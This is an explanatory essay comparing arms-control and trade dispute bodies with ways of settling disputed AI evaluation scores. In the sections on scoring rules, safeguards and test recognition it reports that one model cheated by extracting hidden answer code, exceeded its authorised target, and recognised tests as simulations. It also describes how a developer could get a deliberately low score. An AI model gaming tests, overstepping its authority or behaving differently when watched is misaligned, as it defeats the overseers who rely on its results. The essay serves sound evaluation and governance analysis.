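# Settling disputed measurements: arms control and trade bodies as models for disputed AI evaluation scores

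## What is a contested measurement, and what does it take to settle one?

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site in the west of the country. China called the accusation groundless. The organisation that runs the global network for detecting nuclear tests had recorded two very small tremors that morning, but its head said the cause could not be determined with confidence from the data.

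A contested measurement is a result that one party reports and another party with a stake in it rejects. The stake matters because seismologists with no stake in a faint trace can leave it unexplained for years, but governments seldom can. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that Beijing called the U.S. accusation of a Chinese nuclear test a pretext for doing so.

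Such disagreements are normal under a treaty. States that restrict weapons or food trade write rules that depend on measuring things such as the length of a missile part, the chemical in a sample or the risk in a shipment of beef. Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. In *Nukes Without Limits*, a collection of expert views from the Council on Foreign Relations, she calls occasional disagreements "inevitable", however detailed the treaty. Governments that one day limit AI systems by their test results will have the same problem, which arms control and trade bodies have dealt with for decades.

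### Finding, method and compliance

Suppose a river flows from one state, Upland, into another, Lowland. A treaty between them caps the river's salt at the border at a monthly average of 200 milligrams per litre. On 3 August a Lowland chemist fills a bottle there and measures 212. Lowland announces that Upland has broken the treaty, and Upland denies it.

They could be disagreeing about the finding, the method or the compliance judgement. The finding is a statement of what somebody measured, and they may dispute whether that bottle held 212 milligrams per litre or the chemist misread the dial. Even if the reading was correct, the method may be flawed, because one bottle taken near the bank on a hot afternoon may be a poor guide to a month's average. The compliance judgement is a decision about whether a party has kept an obligation. If the treaty excuses Upland in months of drought, and August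 was such a month, Upland could have complied even with an average of 212.

Each question needs different experts. A second chemist can check the bottle, hydrologists can argue about where and how often to sample, and lawyers can interpret the drought clause. When Upland's ambassador says "there was no violation", Lowland may think Upland is disputing the reading of 212 and pay for another laboratory test, which won't settle a disagreement about the drought clause.

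The Lop Nur dispute can be divided in the same way. The two sides are closer on the finding than their speeches suggest. Nobody disputes that the ground moved or when, but accounts differ on whether it moved once or twice. Floyd (2026), who heads the test ban organisation, reported two events, twelve seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, described a single event of magnitude 2.75, which a station in Kazakhstan had picked up from about 720 kilometres away. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes him as calling it "a singular explosion". NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal at the same minute but could not locate it precisely.

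In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test explosion. Eleven days later, he described the two tremors. The statements are compatible because in the first he classified the signals, which already takes a method, and in the second he reported them.

Most of the technical dispute is about method. The network can identify explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events fell far below that. The United States alleges that China muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which gives the largest recorded reduction in signal as a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and estimates a factor of only 20 to 40 for hard rock like that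 at Lop Nur. At those rates, a 400-ton explosion in rock would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. A small signal could therefore come from a muffled test or from any of a great many harmless events.

NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which fits an explosion, but warned that earthquakes can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. Yeaw ruled out an earthquake. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) re-examined the day using waveform cross-correlation, which compares the shapes of recorded signals, and listed three possibilities: the event was too small for the network to detect, the analysts missed it, or it never happened.

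Even proof of an explosion would not settle whether the treaty had been violated. Article I, in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), bans any nuclear explosion, which the negotiators understood to mean one with a self-sustaining chain reaction. Setting off ordinary explosives in a tunnel does not violate it. The United States did so in Nevada on 30 September 2026, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*, to improve its detection of the kind of muffled test it accuses China of conducting. The legal question is further complicated because China has signed but not ratified the treaty, which is not in force.

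In the American speech that started the dispute, DiNanno (2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*) asserted in a single paragraph that China had conducted nuclear tests, that it had hidden them, and that it hid them because it knew they "violate test ban commitments". He gave no seismic data. Yeaw supplied some on 17 February, after China had rejected all three claims.

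### How a dispute can end

Upland and Lowland can reach a settlement without agreeing about the 212. They might set August aside, start daily sampling in September, and adopt a tolerance, which is a difference between two results that they agree in advance to ignore. This is the most flexible way to end the dispute and the easiest to block, since either side can keep refusing.

They can also let a third party, such as a court or a panel of arbitrators, rule on the dispute. A tribunal can deal with the bottle, the sampling and the drought clause in one decision, though it will depend on experts for the chemistry. Both states must have accepted its authority, usually in the treaty itself, before anyone knew which state would want to use it.

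If the river treaty has twenty members, they may vote to decide the dispute. The vote carries political weight and can settle what the members do next, such as whether to send inspectors. It cannot change how much salt was in the water sample, and a government voting on its neighbour's salt reading may be influenced by its interest in that neighbour's gas.

The remaining option is a new measurement. Chemists from both states collect new samples together and send them to a laboratory both trust. This can settle a dispute about the finding and sometimes one about the method, but not one about how to interpret a drought clause. The new samples must also be taken in time, because water collected in October can't show what the river was like in August. After that, the August finding can be rechecked only if someone kept part of the original sample. The Polish Institute of International Affairs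 (PISM, 2026) sees the same obstacle in the dispute over Lop Nur. It says the years that have passed since 2020 and the lack of an on-site inspection make it hard to resolve the dispute objectively in favour of either government.

States often combine these, for example by agreeing to measure again and accept the result. In the Lop Nur case, none of them has been available. The two governments do not agree, and no tribunal is hearing the case. The council that would vote on an inspection does not yet exist, so nobody can order new measurements on the ground. Floyd said in February that the treaty provides tools for "disputed claims or smaller explosions", but that states can use them only once it enters into force.

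### Binding force

Binding force concerns whether a party must legally accept a ruling and, separately, what happens if it doesn't. Suppose a tribunal finds against Upland under a treaty that makes the tribunal's rulings final. Upland then has a legal duty to cut the salt, but no police force will close its mines. Enforcement usually consists of what other states may do in response. Lowland, for example, might be allowed to stop paying its share of Upland's dams. An advisory opinion creates no duty, but Upland might follow it anyway to keep its good name with the lenders who finance those dams.

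New START shows that a state can refuse what a treaty requires and can also promise to observe limits that no longer bind it. The treaty gave each side the right to inspect the other's nuclear bases. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted. In 2023, as CFR notes, President Putin halted access while the treaty was still in force, and the United States could not compel Russia to admit inspectors. The legal limits on numbers ended when the treaty expired. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister told parliament six days later that Russia would keep within those limits for as long as the United States did.

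Legal duties are still useful, because they at least give other states an agreed ground for complaint when someone breaks them. In the same speech, DiNanno complained that Russia had ignored its pledges of the early 1990s on short-range nuclear weapons. Those pledges were political and never had the force of law.

### The four bodies

Under New START, the United States and Russia counted and inspected each other's missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission handled their questions about how to apply the rules. It ended with the treaty on 5 February 2026.

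The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 has a network that monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive traces. The network is already running, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified by February 2026. The treaty has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force, so the test ban organisation's Executive Council has never met.

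The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Outside laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests analyse samples for chemical weapons and the traces they leave. Its own Executive Council, made up of elected member states, considers questions of compliance.

World Trade Organization (WTO) panels rule on complaints under the organization's trade agreements. When a complaint depends on how risky a food is, a panel can consult scientific experts, who mostly assess existing evidence rather than make new measurements. Panels still hear cases, but the appeals body above them has had too few members to hear new appeals since December 2019.

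### Why an AI test score could become one of these disputes

An AI evaluation score is the result of running an AI model on a fixed set of tasks under stated conditions. It might be the share of a hundred computer break-in exercises that a model completes within a set budget, using a particular harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts and limits during a test. States might write such a score into an agreement for the same reason that Upland and Lowland wrote in milligrams of salt. They worry about what a model can do, and a test is the closest available measure, since satellites can't photograph a model's abilities and the size of a data centre indicates them only roughly. No treaty sets a limit on such scores yet, but one could forbid the release of any model that completes more than 20 of the hundred exercises until its developer has added safeguards. If one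 state's laboratory then reports 17 and another's reports 26, a release worth billions may depend on which of them is right.

### What to compare

A missile commission and a food-safety panel can be compared on composition, timelines, binding force and record, although they appear to have little in common.

Composition means who sits on the body and who chose them. The Bilateral Consultative Commission consisted of the two parties' own delegations, so it had no neutral members. The CTBT forbids the organisation's technical staff to take instructions from any government, but leaves the decision on inspections to a council of governments. Composition matters because a body of chemists can vouch for the 212 but has no standing to say that Upland broke its word.

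Timelines matter because evidence decays and parties lose patience. Under the CTBT, a state would have 48 hours to answer another's request for clarification. The New START commission had to meet only twice a year, unless the parties agreed otherwise, according to the State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). The United States made its charge about June 2020 public more than five and a half years later.

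A body's rules can make its binding force look strong even when that force depends on what other states are prepared to do, so the rules have to be read alongside the record of what the body has decided and whether anyone complied. That record is harder to interpret than the rules. The CTBT's Executive Council has no record to examine. The New START commission worked in confidence unless both parties chose to publish, so outsiders can judge only part of what it settled. A short list of disputes may mean that the parties kept the rules, that they settled disputes privately, or that they had stopped bringing complaints because nothing came of them.

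## Why do two parties get different scores for the same AI model?

A developer runs its new model on 200 tasks and reports that it completed 46% of them. A state inspectorate also tests the model and reports 55%. Suppose an agreement between states sets the limit for release at 50%. One side could be lying, but two honest laboratories can also end up nine points apart for several ordinary reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

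### Chance

Assume that each laboratory drew its own 200 tasks at random from one large pool and ran the model in exactly the same way. One of them may still have drawn an easier set. The standard error of the difference measures this kind of luck. It is roughly how far apart two such scores tend to fall when nothing real separates them:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. For scores of 0.46 and 0.55 on 200 tasks each, the standard error is about 5 points. Dividing the 9-point gap by the standard error gives a z of about 1.8. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7 times in 100, so chance could explain it. With 800 tasks each and the same two scores, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points and z rises to about 3.6. Luck alone would then produce a gap at least that wide about 3 times in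 10,000, which makes chance a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't identify the actual cause.

The smaller test also cannot show whether the true rate is above or below the 50% limit, whichever laboratory is right. With 200 tasks, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the developer's 46% is compatible with a true rate of 52%, and the inspectorate's 55% with a true rate of 49%.

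The formula assumes independent samples, which means that the tasks one laboratory draws don't affect which tasks the other draws, and that success on one task doesn't make success on the next more likely. If the pool contains ten near-copies of each exercise, a model that solves one will probably solve all ten, and the real error is larger than 5 points.

When both laboratories run the same 200 tasks, neither can draw an easier set, and a different formula applies. What matters now is the tasks on which their results disagree. Let b be the share that the model passed only in the inspectorate's run, and c the share that it passed only in the developer's:

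SE = √[ (b + c − (b − c)²)/n ]

The developer counted 92 passes and the inspectorate 110. If they disagree on 30 tasks, with the inspectorate recording a pass on 24 and the developer on 6, the standard error is about 2.7 points and z is 3.4. If they disagree on 100 tasks, split 59 to 41, the standard error is 5 points and z is 1.8. Both cases give the same headline scores, so the laboratories can't tell which one applies until they exchange results task by task.

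Even on identical tasks, scores depend somewhat on luck, because a model generates its words partly at random and can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An international network of government AI safety institutes, which has run joint tests since 2024, measured how often this happens. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the institutes gave two openly available models ten attempts at each of 79 computer-security puzzles. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did so on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a few repeats give most of the benefit. The other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, ran 156 tasks only once for each pairing of model and language. Seah and colleagues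 note that a 2% difference there amounts to about three tasks.

### Harness and effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests AI models on small, unfamiliar games they must work out without instructions. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in September 2026 and published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harnesses used. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

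The two figures also differ in effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% in the other harness at "high", one notch above the middle of the scale. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum (62.7% against 98.6%) and 45 at high (54.8% against 99.9%). Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, where scores ran from 17.5% to 62.7%, but hardly any in the other, where the lowest score was 96.7%. A laboratory that reports its effort setting but not its harness therefore gives the other side very little information.

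This measurement was already disputed before Astra appeared. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% with the official harness, and OpenAI publicly objected to the method in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games under those conditions. It scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them.

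OpenAI complained that nobody uses the model the way ARC Prize tested it, since ChatGPT has both settings switched on. It did not claim that ARC Prize had misread a result. ARC Prize defends the plain harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, which makes the scores comparable. Both are sound arguments, but about different questions. ARC Prize has since decided to report both results with labels, which is sensible for a leaderboard but would not help a treaty that sets a single limit. People also leave out the labels when they repeat the scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% in its launch coverage without saying that the harnesses differed.

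OpenAI was arguing for a higher score. Under a limit on capability, a developer would want a lower one, and could get it in a respectable-looking way by testing the model with a bare harness at low effort. If the limit is meant to restrict what users can do with a model, the score from the stronger harness is the better guide, at least where users will have a similar harness.

The safety institutes ran into the same problem in their first joint exercise, in late 2024, although they had no commercial stake in the scores. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, on public benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension, with some questions that have no answer). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores side by side.

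| Institute | GSM8K, % | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, the institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the disagreement to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to how much text each allowed the model to write. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. If the published margins are standard errors, that is about twice the difference expected by chance under the formula for independent samples. Under a treaty with a tolerance of one point, this gap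 would have caused a dispute even though the institutes were doing their best to agree.

The SQuAD2.0 gap arose because the Americans had spent extra time on their prompts, which improved the model's performance, and not because of a bug. The institutes concluded that the appropriate amount of tuning depends on the purpose of the test, and they suggested reporting a range of scores across different prompts.

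Some settings matter less. In the third exercise, the British, Australian and EU testers started from a shared set-up and changed one thing at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt did not significantly change success rates. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Seah and colleagues report that one model averaged 67.5% success on one set of security puzzles and 10.5% on a harder set, so a limit on "cyber capability" would be meaningless unless it specified which puzzles to use.

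Temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, hurt one model and barely affected the other. The report's detailed analysis identifies Model E as the sensitive one, but its list of key findings names Model F, as does UK AISI's summary of the work, *International joint testing exercise*. The graphs and the statistical model both point to Model E.

Scores can match when two parties use the same harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, checked its own set-up for a coding benchmark by running OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. CAIS states in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

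### Scoring rules

Two laboratories can agree on everything a model did and still give it different scores. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) published three such estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, all from the same evaluation.

Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of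 13 to 11,400 hours.

The estimates are so far apart because few tasks in the suite are long enough to measure a horizon in this range precisely. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the informative long tasks.

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. A treaty body enforcing a numerical limit could not disregard the number so easily. It would need a rule on cheating, and the best rule depends on the risk. Failing a model that cheats makes sense if the worry is how much honest software work it can do. But if the worry is that it could break into computer systems, a model that finds a hole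 in the test software has shown some of that ability.

Scores also depend on who marks the records. In the fraud and data-leak half of the third joint exercise, human annotators and two AI judge models marked the same records as safe or unsafe. One judge model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some of the disagreement came from errors by the judge models, and some came from unclear rules. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question, humans failed it because it had started, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished. The human annotators also disagreed with one another at times.

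Two parties can get different scores even from the same results if they use different scoring rules. Many of the security puzzles had both passes and failures over ten attempts. Averaging the attempts gives partial credit for those puzzles, while a rule known as pass@10 gives full credit for a single success. Pass@10 fits situations where an attacker can keep trying, and it would raise almost any model's score.

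### Faulty tasks

A test can contain questions with wrong answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which leaves 338. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, reports that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The stable ranking would reassure anyone comparing models, but the higher scores could push a developer's model past a fixed limit even though the model hadn't changed.

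SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, has similar problems. In each task, the model has to change a piece of software, and automatic tests then check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended the benchmark in February to replace one that OpenAI had found defective. In July, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

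An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which produced 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and their verdicts produced 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts the faults into four types:

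- tests that reject correct solutions because they demand details the prompt never mentioned
- prompts that leave out requirements
- prompts that point to the wrong behaviour
- tests so thin that an incomplete solution passes

The thin tests raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them. The best models were passing 80.3% of the 731 tasks, so if 200 tasks are broken, at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. The audit is also incomplete, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge a benchmark on which it competes, but its published method and the engineers' separate verdicts make the result more credible.

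If both parties use the same faulty tasks, they will make the same mistake and may never notice. Their scores differ when only one of them fixes the test. In the developer's run, the model passed 92 of 200 tasks, or 46%. If the inspectorate finds that 33 of the tasks the model failed were impossible and removes them, the score becomes 92 out of 167, or 55%, which accounts for the whole gap. Having 33 broken tasks in 200 is about half the rate OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro.

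Problems with the test computer can also make scores differ. In the third joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or failed connections in 40% of one model's failed attempts at the security puzzles and 13% of the other's. One prompt told the model to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Most of the affected puzzles could still be solved another way, so the percentages are an upper bound on the share of failures these problems caused.

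### Model versions and safeguards

The laboratories may not have tested the same model, because developers can revise a model without changing the product's name. The institutes' pilot report lists the exact version and quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power) among the details that can change a score.

Safeguards make a larger difference in principle. A commercial model usually has extra layers that block dangerous requests, and a tester whose request is refused learns little about what the model could do without those layers. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol in its final form and in a "railfree" version. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", against 0% for Astra. OpenAI states that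 condition only for Sol, so a reader cannot be sure that Astra was also tested without safeguards.

The developer in the opening example might have tested the product as customers receive it, while the inspectorate tested a version with its safeguards removed. Both scores could be right. An agreement would have to state which version its limit covers, and the choice isn't obvious, because safeguards protect the public only until someone gets around them.

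### When a model recognises a test

Some models show signs of noticing that they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. In the third joint exercise, one agent was asked to create a fake identity and file an official application with it. The agent did so while describing the task as a simulation. Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. They attributed many of these cases to unrealistic tools, which the institutes had written to imitate real services.

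Those are small numbers, and they don't show how much recognition changes a score. It could change the score in either direction. A model might act more cautiously because it identifies the situation as a test, or do something harmful because it treats the harm as fictional. Two laboratories whose tests differ in realism could then get different scores for the same model, and neither score would reliably predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Repeating the same test would probably produce the same behaviour. More realistic tasks help, but no party can prove to another that the model didn't recognise its test.

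### What a rerun can settle

Measuring again can settle a dispute when the parties agree on what they meant to measure and one of them was unlucky or made a mistake. Singapore's GSM8K score was such a case, but comparing code and logs settled it, and a rerun without that step would have returned about 89.9 again. When each party would defend its own test conditions, a rerun only reproduces the disagreement. ARC Prize could test Astra every week and keep getting one score near 63% and another near 100%, depending on the conditions.

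| Cause | Can a rerun settle it? | What the parties need to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes, with more tasks or more attempts | The number of each, and a tolerance |
| Error in the test software | Yes, once both sides have compared code and logs | A duty to keep and share them |
| Different model version | Yes, if both can get the same one | Which version and safeguards the limit covers |
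| Harness and effort | No | One set-up, or a rule for choosing it |
| Scoring rules | No, though re-marking the old records shows the size of the effect | How to treat cheating, partial results and repeated attempts |
| Faulty tasks | Only after repair | Who decides that a task is broken, and whether old scores change |
| Test recognition | No | How realistic the test must be, and what counts as a sign of recognition |

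A rerun also requires someone able to carry it out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documented roles of all ten member institutes in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and annotated results in Kiswahili for the third exercise, but the paper found no record of it running a model. A state in that position could dispute a score without being able to produce its own.

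The parties have to make the agreements in the last column before the scores are out, because afterwards each side knows which method favours it. A developer whose model scores 46% under one harness and 55% under another will find good technical reasons to prefer the first. After the pilot, even the institutes, which had no release depending on their results, discussed registering their methods before the next test.

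## How did the United States and Russia settle technical disagreements under New START?

New START entered into force in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet three limits. Each could keep up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including empty launchers. Each government declared its own numbers, and the other checked them with satellites and inspectors.

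The START Treaty of 1991 assigned a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type. Under New START, as NTI's *New START Treaty* explains, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile, although the host could cover them first. This made the count more accurate but gave the two sides more to argue about, such as what a cover might be hiding or what a radiation detector should be able to detect.

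### Two delegations and no referee

Article XII of the treaty, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026), creates the Bilateral Consultative Commission in a single sentence. Part Six of the Protocol, the much longer technical text that formed part of the treaty, sets out the commission's powers and procedures. The negotiators modelled the commission closely on the one used under START, according to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

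A commissioner led each country's delegation. Either side could call a session and put any question on the agenda, and each paid its own costs. The commission had no chair with a casting vote and no outside arbiter. The Protocol authorized it to resolve questions of compliance, but it could do so only when both delegations agreed.

A dispute did not oblige either side to stop what it was doing. If one side deployed a new long-range weapon and denied that the treaty covered it, the other could take the matter to the commission. The deploying side had to try to resolve the dispute there but did not have to delay deployment in the meantime. American negotiators had an interest in this rule because they had told the Russians that future long-range weapons without nuclear warheads would not count as a new kind of weapon under the treaty.

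The best-known candidates were Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. In February 2026 the United States complained that New START had constrained neither weapon. Russia replied that including them would have required renegotiating the whole treaty.

The delegations met in confidence, but their written agreements were public unless the two sides decided otherwise, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. Outsiders know about the unsettled disputes mainly from complaints that one government made in public.

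### Changing the rules without amending the treaty

An amendment to New START needed the same approval as the treaty itself, which in the United States meant the consent of the Senate. Article XV offered a quicker route for technical matters by letting the commission change the Protocol, including its annexes, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Part Six also allowed the commission to agree on additional measures to make the treaty work better. The delegations could negotiate an amendment in their sessions, but they could not bring it into force.

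The two delegations used these powers to sign eight numbered agreements between 2012 and 2017. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) dealt with recordings of missile flight data, and most of the others are just as specialised.

| No. | Date | Subject | Authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February 2012 | How each side demonstrates its recordings of flight data and the equipment that plays them | The treaty in general |
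| 2 | 7 February 2012 | Which part of a flight the data must cover | The treaty in general |
| 3 | 21 September 2012 | The chance to buy the other side's playback equipment | Additional measures |
| 4 | 21 September 2012 | Seals that reveal tampering with stored radiation detectors | Additional measures |
| 5 | 28 February 2014 | An extra measurement of the covers on Trident II missiles | Additional measures |
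| 6 | 20 October 2015 | A later deadline for the yearly discussion of flight data | Article XV |
| 7 | 11 April 2017 | A revised list of American radiation detectors, and controls on access to detectors | Article XV |
| 8 | 24 October 2017 | Different dates for the data exchange in 2018 | Article XV |

All eight agreements took effect on signature. Agreement No. 8 is typical of what the commission could do quickly. The three limits began to apply on 5 February 2018, but the regular six-monthly data update would have covered the period to 28 February. The delegations moved the end of that period to 5 February so that each side's figures would describe the day the limits took effect, a change that gave neither side an advantage.

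### The covers on Trident II missiles

American ballistic-missile submarines carry Trident II missiles, whose warheads travel in reentry vehicles on the missile's front section. The Americans covered that section before Russian inspectors viewed it, to protect the design. The inspectors had to be sure that the cover was not hiding an extra warhead.

The problem predated New START. The 1991 treaty counted each Trident II missile as carrying eight warheads, and the other parties wanted confirmation that it carried no more. On 7–9 February 2005, the United States held a demonstration at its submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, to show how the cover fitted. It used a device that measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The United States then offered to repeat the measurement at real inspections, where a matching distance would show that the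 cover was sitting as it had at Kings Bay.

By November 2005 the two sides had agreed on everything except how many times to measure. A leaked and incomplete American cable, US Mission Geneva's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005), describes a working group meeting where the Russians offered two options. Under the first, each of two groups of inspectors would watch two measurements, and the sides would average all four. Under the second, each group would watch one measurement, and more would follow if the two results differed by more than 3 centimetres. The Americans had already rejected a proposal much like the first option, and they took the second back to their delegation to study.

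The two sides settled later that month on terms close to the second option. Under the U.S. Government's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), each group would watch one measurement. If both results fell within 3 centimetres of a benchmark (23 centimetres for one configuration of the missile and 24 for the other), the inspectors would put an asterisk in the report where they would normally have confirmed a number of warheads. A note would explain that the measurement had "indirectly confirmed" that there were no more than eight.

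START expired in December 2009, and the arrangement had to be made again under its successor. Agreement No. 5 did this in February 2014, nine years after the demonstration and three years after New START entered into force. It set out the following procedure:

1. Before the viewing, the whole inspection team may examine the measuring device, to check that it is equivalent to the one used at Kings Bay.
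2. The inspectors view the covered front section in subgroups.
3. When the last subgroup has finished, its members watch the Americans install the device and take two measurements.
4. The inspectors read the two results and calculate the average.
5. The average must lie within 3 centimetres of the benchmark, which is 23 centimetres for a Type A cover and 24 for a Type B cover.
6. Both sides have the results in the inspection report.

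The benchmarks and the tolerance are the same as in 2005, but the 2014 test is slightly looser because only the average had to be within 3 centimetres of the benchmark. In 2005 each measurement had to be within that range before anyone averaged them. Readings of 19 and 26 centimetres on a Type A cover would have failed the 2005 test, because 19 is 4 centimetres short of the benchmark, but would have passed the 2014 test with an average of 22.5.

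The agreement also gave the measurement a narrower stated purpose, which was to confirm that the cover was installed as it had been at the demonstration. The measurement was not meant to show how many warheads there were, and inspectors still had to count those by looking at the covered front section.

Several features made this dispute easier to settle than most. The benchmark came from a demonstration held for the purpose, so neither side had to accept a figure the other had produced alone. The Americans handled the device, so inspectors did not touch a nuclear missile, while the Russians examined the device and read the result. The sides also agreed on the tolerance before any particular missile was in question. Above all, the United States lost very little by allowing the extra measurement. It did not have to give up a missile, reveal a design or admit wrongdoing.

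The agreement did not specify what would happen if the average fell outside the tolerance. Under the treaty's general rules, the inspectors could record an ambiguity in their report, the host could add a clarification, and either side could raise the matter in the commission. A failed measurement would have started a discussion between the two governments, with no third party to decide the dispute.

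The United States had similar doubts about Russian covers. Another U.S. Government statement, on Russia's SS-25 missile, gives the official measurements of a cover at a demonstration, including an assembled length of 229 centimetres. Russia was to add cover measurements, a visual examination and seals to its inspection procedures for that missile.

### Radiation detectors

The front of a missile can carry ballast or decoys as well as warheads, and under New START these objects did not count towards the limit if they were not nuclear. Inspectors could check an object declared non-nuclear with their own radiation detector, which gave each government a reason to be suspicious. The inspectors had to leave the detector in the other side's country, where they might worry about tampering, and the hosts might worry that it would collect more information than it was supposed to.

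Agreement No. 4 dealt with tampering. Inspectors could seal the containers that stored the detectors. The sealing equipment had to be commercially available to both sides, and the host had 30 days to approve a new model or refuse it with reasons. If a seal showed signs of tampering, the inspectors had to hand over the data before leaving the country and attach a copy to their report. The commission would then take up the matter, unless the governments agreed on another way to resolve it.

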